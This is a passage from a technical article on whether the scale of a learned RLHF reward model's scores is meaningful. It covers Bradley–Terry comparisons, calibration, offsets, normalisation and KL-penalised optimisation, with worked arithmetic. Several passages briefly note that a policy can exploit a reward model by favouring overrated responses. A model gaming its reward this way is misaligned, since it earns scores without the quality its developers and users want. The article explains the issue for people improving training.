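# Checking the Scale of a Learned Reward Model Before Reinforcement Learning

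## What a reward model's score is and what it would mean for its scale to be meaningful

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, which estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models towards qualities, such as helpfulness or tone, that nobody can write down as a rule. Training involves far more responses than people could read, so developers fit a reward model to a limited set of human judgments and train the language model to earn high scores from it. Most reward models learn only from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses. Comparisons alone do not give the scores the properties that exam marks have, although the two look alike.

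### From comparisons to a score

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. After pre-training on a large body of text, it can continue a passage fluently, but it does not reliably do what a user wants. RLHF adds three steps, which *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) openly reproduced for the task of summarising Reddit posts.

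The team first uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model on posts with human-written summaries, adjusting its parameters to make such summaries more probable. The model being trained is usually called the policy, and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy from here on.

Next, labellers see two summaries of the same post and pick the one they prefer. The team takes the fine-tuned model, adds a small output layer that returns a number at each token, and trains it on these choices. The score is the number at the token marking the end of the response. Someone who reads the number at an earlier token by mistake gets a value with no defined meaning. Huang and colleagues found these earlier values almost always negative, even in an example whose final score was 0.65.

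In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) holds the policy near its starting point. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the policy receives

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

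where $r$ is the score, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the policy now produces ten times as often as the reference policy costs it about 0.23 points. Score and penalty are in the same currency, so the size of a point matters to training.

The bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it by giving each item a positive strength and setting the chance that a judge prefers one item to its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives

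$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose two responses have scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Their strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores, are 3.32 and 1.22. The first response has 73% of the total strength, so the model implies that people prefer it 73% of the time. A gap of two points implies 88%, and equal scores imply 50%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores.

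Training minimises the average, over all labelled pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

For the pair above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if not. Suppose 100 people judged this pair and 73 picked the first response. The average loss would be lowest at a score gap of $\log(73/27)$, or 0.99. A one-point gap therefore corresponds to roughly a 73–27 split of opinion, provided people choose as the formula assumes and the reward model fits their choices well. Real datasets rarely have 100 votes on a pair, so the reward model has to infer these rates from many different pairs with few votes each.

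### Four questions about the scale

"Is the scale meaningful?" runs together four questions, and a reward model can pass on one and fail on another.

Comparisons between responses determine only the differences between their scores, so a score of zero has no meaning by itself, just as measuring height differences between points on an island doesn't show how high any of them is above the sea. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". An excellent response may therefore score −3. Zero would have a meaning if it marked, for example, equality with a known response to the same prompt. A positive score would then predict that people prefer the new response more often than not.

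Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point gap implies the same strength of preference anywhere on the scale. Whether the scores are 0.2 and 1.2 or 7.2 and 8.2, the higher-scored response should be preferred 73% of the time. Real annotators' choices may not fit this formula. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe models that multiply the score difference by a number for each annotator's reliability. With a one-point gap, an annotator whose multiplier is 2 agrees with the scores 88% of the time, and one whose multiplier is 0.5 agrees 62% of the time. The same annotator may also be reliable on some kinds of prompt and erratic on others, in which case the meaning of a point changes with the subject.

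The choice of loss can also change the unit of the scores. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss to reflect how strongly raters preferred one response. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3, so a three-point score gap corresponds to even odds in the loss, while the plain formula implies 95%. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after its benefit shrank as training scaled up. These changes may not affect ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher. For example, doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but raises an implied preference probability of 73% to 88%.

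Scores can't be reliably compared across prompts, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. Each prompt therefore has its own unknown offset, a constant that could be added to all its scores without affecting any comparison. The average scores of two policies tested on the same prompts can still be compared, because each prompt's offset cancels. The offsets don't cancel when a developer keeps every response scoring above 1.0 for later training, so this rule may favour prompts with high offsets over good responses.

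A reward model's scores may not stay valid on text that the policy has yet to produce. The reward model learns from responses that earlier models wrote, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. Liu and colleagues point out that the policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, where accurate predictions on the old data don't guarantee accurate scores. A mild version of the problem appears before any reinforcement learning. In the Reddit data, the training comparisons cover 47 distinct pairings of source models, while the validation comparisons cover 241. Huang and colleagues attribute their reward models' lower validation accuracy to this unfamiliar material.

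### Three things called calibration

Researchers who set out to "calibrate" a reward model may be doing any of three different jobs.

Probability calibration means that the preference probabilities implied by score differences match the rates at which people prefer one response to the other. *RewardUQ* (2026) formally requires that, among all pairs to which the reward model assigns probability $p$, the first response wins a fraction $p$ of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting pairs into bins of similar predicted probability and averaging the gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin has 600 pairs, with an average prediction of 73% and an observed rate of 65%, and the other has 400 pairs, with an average prediction of 90% and an observed rate of 88%. The ECE is $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 2 = 5.6$ percentage points.

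Researchers at the AI company Anthropic made this check before reinforcement learning in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They plotted the reward model's accuracy against the difference between two responses' scores, beside the curve that perfect calibration would give. This mattered to them because, if scores encode preference probabilities, a policy that robustly reaches a given score should beat reference models at a predictable rate. They expected this to hold only if the text resembled the training data, the users resembled the crowdworkers, and the scores stayed within the range they had tested. Reinforcement learning tends to push the text away from the training data and the scores beyond the tested range.

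Quantile calibration replaces a score by the share of reference-policy responses to the same prompt that it beats. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, define it as

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) > r(x,z)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) = r(x,z)\}\Big].$$

This measure compares a response with responses $z$ drawn from the reference policy, counts a win as 1 and a tie as a half, and averages the results. A response that outscores 80 of 100 draws gets 0.80. The result means the same thing on every prompt, so it can be compared across prompts, and its midpoint of 0.5 serves as a zero point. However, it discards the size of the gaps between scores. The reward model's scores also still determine which response wins, so 0.80 need not mean that people would prefer the response 80% of the time.

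Lastly, "calibration" can mean removing a known bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats a score as the sum of a true reward and a term that depends only on some measurable trait, such as length. It estimates that term from the average score of responses of similar length and subtracts it. Across 33 reward models, this raised results on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a designated better answer, by 3.11 points on average. The method assumes that length is unrelated to true quality on average. If longer answers really are better, it subtracts some of the true reward along with the bias. *CHARM* (2025) uses "calibration" for correcting another bias, in which a reward model scores the output of particular language models too highly. It corrects this with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers.

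Rescaling scores to improve probability calibration does not change the order of responses, and neither does quantile calibration within a prompt, given enough draws to separate close scores. Bias removal, which here means correcting scores for length, style or source, is meant to change the order. Calibration of a language model's stated confidence is different from all of these. It concerns whether answers the model gives with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time, whereas a reward model's probabilities concern what people prefer.

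### Where learned reward models remain in use

Many training runs in 2026 avoid learned scores where possible. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the solution or run code against tests, and a reward of 1 or 0 then simply means that the response passed or failed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says such rules give reproducible rewards and have no learned parameters, but can score only aspects of a response that have an unambiguous right answer. Liu and colleagues therefore regard them as complementary to RLHF.

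NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) had its main reinforcement learning stage in 21 environments, most of them built around checkable tasks, followed by a separate RLHF stage for instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. Its reward model is generative: a language model that writes out an assessment. The Bradley–Terry arithmetic therefore does not apply directly to its output. For tasks such as writing, role-play and translation, *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, combines rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models, which give a complete response one number. Its developers value the outcome models for their steady signal and efficient training, but consider them easier for a policy to exploit than the generative models.

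*Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a controlled comparison that varied the training prompts and the source of reward separately, suggests that a learned score is useful for training. On mathematics and code, training on chat prompts with a reward model nearly matched training on mathematics with a checker. On open-ended tasks, the gains depended on using a reward model, and with a checker they levelled off whichever prompts were used. The models were small (those trained from base had at most 8 billion parameters) and answered without extended reasoning, so the result may not transfer to the largest systems.

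### Whether differences are enough

Researchers disagree about whether the scale of such a score needs attention before training. Some hold that only differences between scores matter and that normalisation during training handles the rest. The loss lends this view support because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it requires only correctly ranked pairs, not absolute labels. Liu and colleagues recommend either imposing a normalisation constraint or interpreting the reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it induces.

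Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to one prompt and normalises their rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. *GLM-5* uses this formula on right-or-wrong rewards in its reasoning stage, but it also applies to learned scores. For example, four responses with scores 1.2, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 become 1.41, 0.40, −0.61 and −1.21. Adding 50 points to all four scores, or tripling them, leaves the normalised values unchanged. This raises the question of why one should test the zero and unit of a reward model's scale if the algorithm then discards them.

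The opposing view is that someone must anchor and test the scale first. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons don't fix the level of the scores, and that they don't fix the unit either if the amount of noise in people's choices must also be learned. The proposed remedy adds two probabilities for each response, that its quality exceeds a lower threshold and that it exceeds a higher one (as if raters had also answered "is it acceptable?" and "is it excellent?"). Together, these probabilities determine the mean and spread of the response's quality.

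*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes simpler anchors, such as subtracting the average score over a dataset or fixing an "I don't know" response at zero. According to the paper, the choice of anchor can substantially affect exploration and stability when data are limited. The paper identifies the same problem as proponents of anchoring, but its own method needs no anchor because added constants do not affect it.

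Both camps agree that comparisons leave the zero point of the scale undetermined, but they disagree about the gaps between scores. Take a second group of four responses, with scores 0.507, 0.502, 0.497 and 0.494. After normalisation they too become 1.41, 0.40, −0.61 and −1.21. Under the original scores, the best response should beat the worst 79% of the time in the first group and about 50% of the time in the second, but the normalised rewards are identical. Normalisation is harmless here only if the discarded gap sizes carried no useful information, which depends on whether the scores' unit was meaningful to begin with.

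It also doesn't protect against overrated responses. If the policy produces a phrasing that the reward model scores too highly, that response scores well above the others in its group, and training reinforces it most strongly. An anchored zero would reveal the error only if people also judged responses of that kind.

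## What comparisons leave undetermined, and where reinforcement learning depends on it

Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the reward model's scale, and a little algebra shows what else they don't determine. Whether this matters depends on what the training code does with a score besides comparing it with other scores for the same prompt.

### What the likelihood fixes

Take a prompt $x$ and add some number $f(x)$ to the score of every response to it. The difference that enters the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

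$$\big[r(x,y_1)+f(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+f(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so every preference probability stays the same, and so does the likelihood of whatever the labellers chose. The number can differ from prompt to prompt, say 50 for a tax question and −7 for a request for a poem. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a term. Asking people to rank ten responses instead of two doesn't help. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes out the proof for full rankings, where the factor $e^{f(x)}$ turns up in every numerator and every denominator and cancels.

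Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, so it depends on initialisation and chance. Huang and colleagues trained each size of reward model with four random seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average validation score had a standard deviation of 2.39 points across seeds, while accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points. The spread of the scores was much more consistent than their level, at 1.36 ± 0.21 points.

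Doubling the scores, however, also doubles the differences between them, which turns an implied preference of 73% into one of 88%. If 73 of 100 people chose the first response, doubling raises the average loss on that pair from 0.58 to 0.67. In principle, therefore, data of this kind determine the unit of the scores.

Comparisons reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards only because people disagree. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner could recover from unlimited data of various kinds. In one case, labellers make mistakes in the Bradley–Terry pattern, more often when two options are close in value, so the error rates reveal the sizes of the gaps. In another, labellers never err, and their choices reveal only the order. Any positive rescaling of the rewards then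 fits the choices equally well, and in some environments so does any transformation that preserves order and leaves zero at zero. Noisy labellers are therefore more informative than perfect ones, provided the noise has exactly the assumed form and the learner sees each pair many times. Skalse and colleagues stress both conditions and doubt that human data meet the first.

Their results also show how comparisons can fix the reward's zero point. If labellers may compare a stretch of behaviour with an empty one, whose reward is zero by definition, the comparisons fully determine the reward of every event that can happen. If labellers compare only complete episodes, a constant shared by all episodes remains undetermined. Preference data for language models determine even less, because each prompt has its own undetermined constant.

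Comparing responses to different prompts would fix each prompt's unknown reward constant relative to the others. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons and argue that they improve the labels, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. It's less clear that people can judge whether a good poem is better than a good answer to a tax question, and the paper's experiments don't settle this because they used other reward models as annotators.

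### Why the fitted unit is still unreliable

Real preference datasets usually contain one label per pair. A large network may be able to fit all of these labels, and training can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores. The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the chosen response is ahead by 1 point, 0.13 at 2 points, 0.02 at 4 points and 0.0003 at 8 points. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Statisticians call such data separable. The scale of the scores then depends on when training stops, how large its steps are and whether another term in the loss limits the scores. Huang and colleagues stop after one pass through the data, which limits the growth, but there is no particular reason for the resulting gaps to match the true rate of disagreement.

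Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, claim that binary comparisons inherently lack information about the scale of rewards. Taken literally, this conflicts with Skalse and colleagues' result for noisy labellers, but it is nearly true for the data Poddar and colleagues have in mind, which consist of a few choices by each of many users. A user who answers consistently gives the learner little more than a ranking. The learned scores may then span a wide range for one user and a narrow range for another, which Poddar and colleagues argue makes it harder to train one policy for everybody. They switch to a scheme that keeps the rewards within bounds.

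Label noise shrinks the fitted reward gaps, the opposite effect to separability. Suppose labellers click the wrong button one time in ten. A pair on which 73% of people prefer the first response then shows a 68% majority, and the fitted gap falls from 0.99 to 0.77. A 95% majority shows up as 86%, and its gap falls from 2.94 to 1.82. Because the smaller gap shrinks by 22% and the larger one by 38%, multiplying all the gaps by a single constant cannot restore their original sizes.

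Even without slips of this kind, annotator ability and the true difference in quality between responses enter the formula only as a product. Sun and colleagues consider responses whose quality follows a bell curve. Annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly when their ability times the spread in quality equals 1, and about 78% when it equals 2. Either better annotators or more varied responses could produce this improvement, so a developer can't tell from the labels which of the two they have.

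Sun and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and under smoothness assumptions, a neural network fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers true reward differences. Their error bound contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is roughly the preference probability for the pair. This factor is 4 at 50% and 101 at 99%. It grows because the logistic curve flattens near certainty, so a small error in the probability corresponds to a large error in the reward difference. Moving from 50% to 51% takes a change of 0.04 points in the reward difference, while moving from 98% to 99% takes 0.70.

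A further problem lies in the gradient, which determines how far each pair moves the model during training. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a long vector $h$, the representation, and its last layer computes the score from this vector. For the weights of that layer, the gradient on a pair has size

$$\big(1-\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})\big)\cdot\lVert h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert .$$

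The factor on the left measures how wrong the current prediction is. The other measures how far apart the network's internal representations of the two responses are, regardless of how people judge the responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *When Distance Distracts* and show that a similar product bounds the gradient for the whole network. The representations of a refusal and a harmful answer are far apart, while those of two programs that differ by one logical error are close together. If the reward model is equally wrong about both pairs, training corrects it much less on the programs.

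To check this, Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that the gradient still grew with distance. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. They then weighted each pair's loss by the inverse of its distance, relative to a running average, and report gains of more than 5% on reasoning. Their base models had about 2 and 3 billion parameters. The gains are in ranking, so they don't directly measure the unit. But reweighting would make no difference to a model that had already fitted every pair's true preference rate, so the gain suggests that ordinary training leaves a large error in those rates, and that the error differs between kinds of text. A point of score may then represent a stronger preference among code answers than among refusals.

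### The policy that training aims for

None of this need matter if reinforcement learning is indifferent to the zero and the unit. For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

Writing $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ merges the two sums into one:

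$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} .$$

The lower line of the fraction doesn't sum to 1 over all responses, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

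$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which reweights the reference policy's probabilities by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$.

Adding $f(x)$ to all the scores for the prompt multiplies every numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma, and *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) proves the corresponding result for training with a bonus for randomness instead of the KL penalty. The offsets don't matter even if training stops short of the optimum. When prompts are drawn from a fixed list, they change the average reward of every policy by the same amount, so they can't change which of two policies is better.

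Multiplying all scores by $c$ changes the exponent to $c\,r/\beta$, which equals $r/(\beta/c)$, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their scores are 1.2 and 0.2. Between these two, the best policy produces the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when β is 1, and 88% of the time when β is 0.5 or the scores are doubled. When β is 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that when the penalty is this weak, small score gaps, and errors in those gaps, shift a lot of probability.

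The best argument for ignoring absolute values is that comparisons within a prompt leave only an added constant undetermined, and that constant has no effect on the ideal policy. A developer who tunes β by trial also corrects for the overall unit without measuring it. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any reward function in the equivalent family will do. Their own method, which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the one for which $Z(x)=1$.

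However, a β that suits one reward model may not suit another. Huang and colleagues report using a β of 0.05, and the scores of their largest reward model have a spread of 1.91 points, compared with 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. If the spreads differ only because the models score in different units, 0.05 on the largest model is as weak a penalty as 0.036 on the smaller one. A single β also can't correct a unit that varies between kinds of prompt. If a point represents twice as much preference on code as on chat, the same strength of human preference moves the policy less far from the reference policy on code than on chat.

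Sun and colleagues go further, arguing that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order. They ran more than 12,000 experimental configurations, but evaluated the reward models by best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, so only the order of the scores matters. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the gaps between scores matter too. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often, their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The best policy then produces them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If the scores change to 0, 1 and 4, which preserves the order, the shares become 2%, 5% and 94%. Adjusting β cannot turn one set of scores into the other, because the ratio between the gaps has changed. Skalse and colleagues similarly find purely ordinal data insufficient wherever chance affects the outcome of an action.

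### Where the zero or the unit comes back in

The derivation assumes that the reward contains only the unmodified score and the KL penalty. Training code often changes the score or adds other terms. The table shows how changing the score's offset or unit affects training at each of several common steps.

| Step in training | Adding a constant to one prompt's scores | Doubling every score |
|---|---|---|
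| KL-regularised optimum | No effect | Same as halving β |
| Fixed penalty in place of the score | Can turn the penalty into a prize | Changes how severe the penalty is |
| Threshold on the score | Moves responses across the line | Moves responses across the line, unless it lies at zero |
| Sum with another reward | No effect on the optimum | Doubles this reward's weight against the other |
| Clipping to a fixed range | Can flatten real differences | Can flatten real differences |
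| Gradient without a per-prompt baseline | Same average, more noise | Doubles the score's part of the gradient |
| Choosing prompts by average score | Changes which prompts come out on top | No effect on the ranking of prompts |

Clipping is the simplest of these. If code caps scores at 5, two responses to the same prompt that score 5.2 and 8.0 both end up with 5. If the prompt's offset were four points lower, they would score 1.2 and 4.0, and the cap would leave the 2.8-point gap between them unchanged. Offsets can also affect which prompts are chosen for training. A developer who gives extra training to the prompts with the lowest average scores may be selecting prompts with low offsets instead of hard problems.

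The offset can also fail to cancel in long conversations, where the prompt includes the dialogue so far, part of which the policy wrote. If the training code adds up scores over several turns, the policy can earn reward by steering the conversation towards histories with high offsets.

The row on baselines concerns how training reaches the optimum. A policy-gradient method samples a response and adjusts its probability in proportion to its reward. Suppose a policy with one adjustable parameter produces two responses equally often. With scores 1.2 and 0.2, the sampled gradients are 0.6 and −0.1, which average 0.25. With scores 101.2 and 100.2, they are 50.6 and −50.1, which also average 0.25. Both averages point in the right direction, but the noise is 144 times larger in the second case, so estimating the average to the same precision takes about 20,000 times as many samples. Rafailov and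 colleagues note that the term they would subtract doesn't affect the solution, but that leaving it out can make learning unstable. PPO, which Huang and colleagues use, trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts its prediction, so that network has to learn every prompt's offset.

### A penalty that can turn into a prize

A reward model's score has a defined meaning only at the token that ends a response, so Huang and colleagues give a reward of −1 to summaries that reach the length limit without producing that token. This is meant to discourage rambling, but whether it does depends on the scores that finished summaries receive.

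They publish one example with scores, a Reddit post by a 22-year-old who has fallen for a friend while living with his girlfriend. Their largest reward model gives the human-written reference summary −1.66 and the supervised model's summary −3.42. An unfinished response, which the rule scores at −1, would outscore both. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply that people would prefer a text that breaks off in the middle to the reference summary 66% of the time, and to the supervised model's summary 92% of the time. In the same example, the original model, before any fine-tuning, produced a rambling response that was cut off at the length limit. The rule would have raised its score from −6.72 to −1.

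Adding 3 points to every score for this post raises the finished summaries' scores to 1.34 and −0.42, and the penalty then works as intended. The same human choices underlie both sets of scores. Huang and colleagues shift their scores so that reference summaries average zero, but posts like this one can still occur when the average is zero.

This arithmetic covers only one example, and it didn't predict the outcome of training, since the trained models did learn to end their summaries. That is partly because of the earlier supervised stage, where the team kept the end token distinct from the filler that pads short texts. Higher rewards for good finished summaries probably helped too. On the same post, a summary from the model trained with PPO scores 2.87, well above the −1 for an unfinished one. The danger is greatest early in training and on prompts where every finished response scores badly.

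An offset can also be added at every token. Huang and colleagues optionally rescale the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1 while keeping the batch mean. Models trained this way wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons than models trained without the rescaling, though they did about as well at equal length. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the rewards by a factor and then adding the same small constant at every token. The constant is added more times in a longer summary, so it doesn't cancel between summaries of different lengths for the same prompt. This may explain the change in length.

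### Thresholds and sums

Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The team passed the safety score through the logistic function to get a number between 0 and 1. If this number was below 0.15, or if the team had tagged the prompt as a safety matter, the safety score served as the reward. Otherwise the helpfulness score did. The 0.15 threshold corresponds to a raw safety score of −1.73. If the safety model's offset for an untagged prompt were one point higher, a response that scored −2 would score −1 instead, and the helpfulness score would become its reward.

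The logistic function converts the difference between two scores into a preference probability. Applying it to a single score gives the probability of beating an imaginary response that scores exactly 0, but comparisons don't determine where 0 falls on the scale. A rule like Llama 2's therefore needs responses labelled safe or unsafe to determine where its threshold should be, and that threshold has to mean the same thing on every prompt.

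*KTO* (2024) proves a similar result for a model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, as in prospect theory in psychology. If the reference point stays fixed, adding a constant to the rewards changes how much people value each outcome, but not their preferences between outcomes or the optimal policy. With a reference point of 0, for instance, adding 1 turns a loss of 0.5 into a gain of 0.5.

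When a developer adds two rewards, the offset is harmless, but the unit determines which reward dominates. Suppose a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a learned score gives the correct answer −3 and the wrong one 3. The totals are −2 and 3, so the wrong answer still scores higher, as it would without the checker.

Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models*, had trouble with the scale of a learned reward when training a model to answer questions about satellite images. Questions with a definite answer earned a rule-based reward between 0 and 1, and open-ended questions earned a learned score. The raw scores went far outside the range from 0 to 1, training became very unstable, and the rule-based reward was, in their words, "greatly overshadowed". They then passed the scores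 through logistic and similar functions, but learning became too slow. They suspected that most scores were above 10 or below −10, where these curves are almost flat. Between scores of 10 and 12, the logistic function rises by only 0.00004. They solved the problem by basing the reward on the gap between the response's score and that of a reference answer to the same question.

In a separate experiment, they trained with PPO directly on the raw score. The model did worse than its starting point on nearly every test, and its average accuracy on image classification fell from 84.6% to 81.6%. They suspect that both the reward and poorly chosen settings were to blame. Because they didn't vary the scale while holding everything else constant, these results show what went wrong in one project but don't measure how much a bad scale hurts performance.

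### What group normalisation removes

The swamping is odd because Muhtar and colleagues used GRPO in their main experiments, and GRPO normalises rewards within each question. Since the rule-based and learned rewards applied to different questions, this should have put them on a similar scale. Either their version didn't divide by the standard deviation within each question, or the instability had some other cause.

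Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's offset without a second network to learn it. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the unit to one that depends on how much the sampled responses' scores happen to differ. In the two earlier groups of four responses, the scores ran from −0.1 to 1.2 and from 0.494 to 0.507. Their standard deviations are 0.495 and 0.00495, so dividing by them multiplies the scores by about 2 in the first group and about 200 in the second.

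Because rescaling the reward is equivalent to changing β, this normalisation changes the strength of the KL penalty. GRPO usually leaves the penalty outside the normalisation, so a β of 0.1 acts roughly like 0.05 on the original scores of the varied group and like 0.0005 on those of the uniform group. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original scores, in groups whose responses the reward model scored almost equally.

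That would be tolerable if the tiny differences were real. But if the reward model errs by about 0.05 points from one response to the next, most of the variation in a group whose scores all lie within 0.05 of each other is error, and normalisation gives it the same weight as a difference of a whole point elsewhere. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this offers little protection here. In the whitening code that Huang and colleagues print, the constant is $10^{-8}$, and the variance of the uniform group is more than 2,000 times larger. A developer can skip such groups, but then someone has to decide how small a spread is too small. Subtracting the mean without dividing keeps the sizes of the gaps, so both options need a trustworthy unit.

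Normalisation also does not correct a misplaced penalty. Suppose three finished summaries score −3.4, −3.0 and −2.6, and an unfinished one gets a fixed penalty of −1. After normalisation, the unfinished summary has a reward of 1.65 and the other three have negative rewards. The algorithm removes the offset only after the penalty has entered the group, when the unfinished summary already ranks above the finished ones.

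## How optimisation magnifies errors in the score

The best policy under a KL penalty weights responses by exp(score/β), so overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds against every other response by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 0.2. The harm depends on the kind of error. A spacing error keeps the responses in the right order but gets the gaps between their scores wrong, while a ranking error scores a worse response above a better one. Ranking errors are most dangerous among rare responses, because the training data contain few examples that would correct their scores.

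### Right order, wrong spacing

In the earlier example, three equally likely responses had scores of 0, 1 and 2. If those are their true values, a reward model that scores them 0, 1 and 8 ranks every pair correctly but stretches the gap between the top two from 1 point to 7. With accurate scores and β at 1, the best policy produces the top response 67% of the time, as before, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.27 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). With the stretched scores and the same β, the best policy produces the top response 99.9% of the time, and the divergence is 1.09 nats.

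The stretched scores raise the average true value from 1.58 to 2.00, a gain of 0.42 points for an extra 0.82 nats of distance from the reference policy. Setting β to 1 means that each extra nat must add at least one point to be worthwhile, so this gain is too small. After subtracting the distance penalty from the true value, the intended policy scores 1.31 and the distorted policy 0.91, compared with 1.00 for the untrained reference policy, so by the developer's own standard, training on the stretched scores was worse than not training, even though they ranked the responses perfectly.

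Someone who cared only about true value would still prefer the distorted policy. But the penalty guards against a noisy or misspecified reward model, as Liu and colleagues explain, and when the total distance is limited, moving further on one prompt leaves less room to move on others. Suppose we add a second prompt with the same true values and accurate scores, and raise β to about 3.4, so that the policy moves no further across the two prompts together than it would have with accurate scores on both. The prompt with the stretched gap then accounts for 95% of the total distance. The policy gives the top response 82% of the time on that prompt and 44% on the other, instead of 67% on both, and the average true value falls from 1.58 to 1.47. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024),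 so this competition between prompts can arise without anyone choosing it.

Spacing errors alone can't make the trained policy's responses worse on average than the reference policy's. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that if the score equals true quality, the trained policy is at least as likely as the reference policy to exceed any level of quality. The proof uses only the fact that a response's weight rises with its quality, so it also covers scores that are badly spaced but correctly ordered.

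### A rare response in the wrong place

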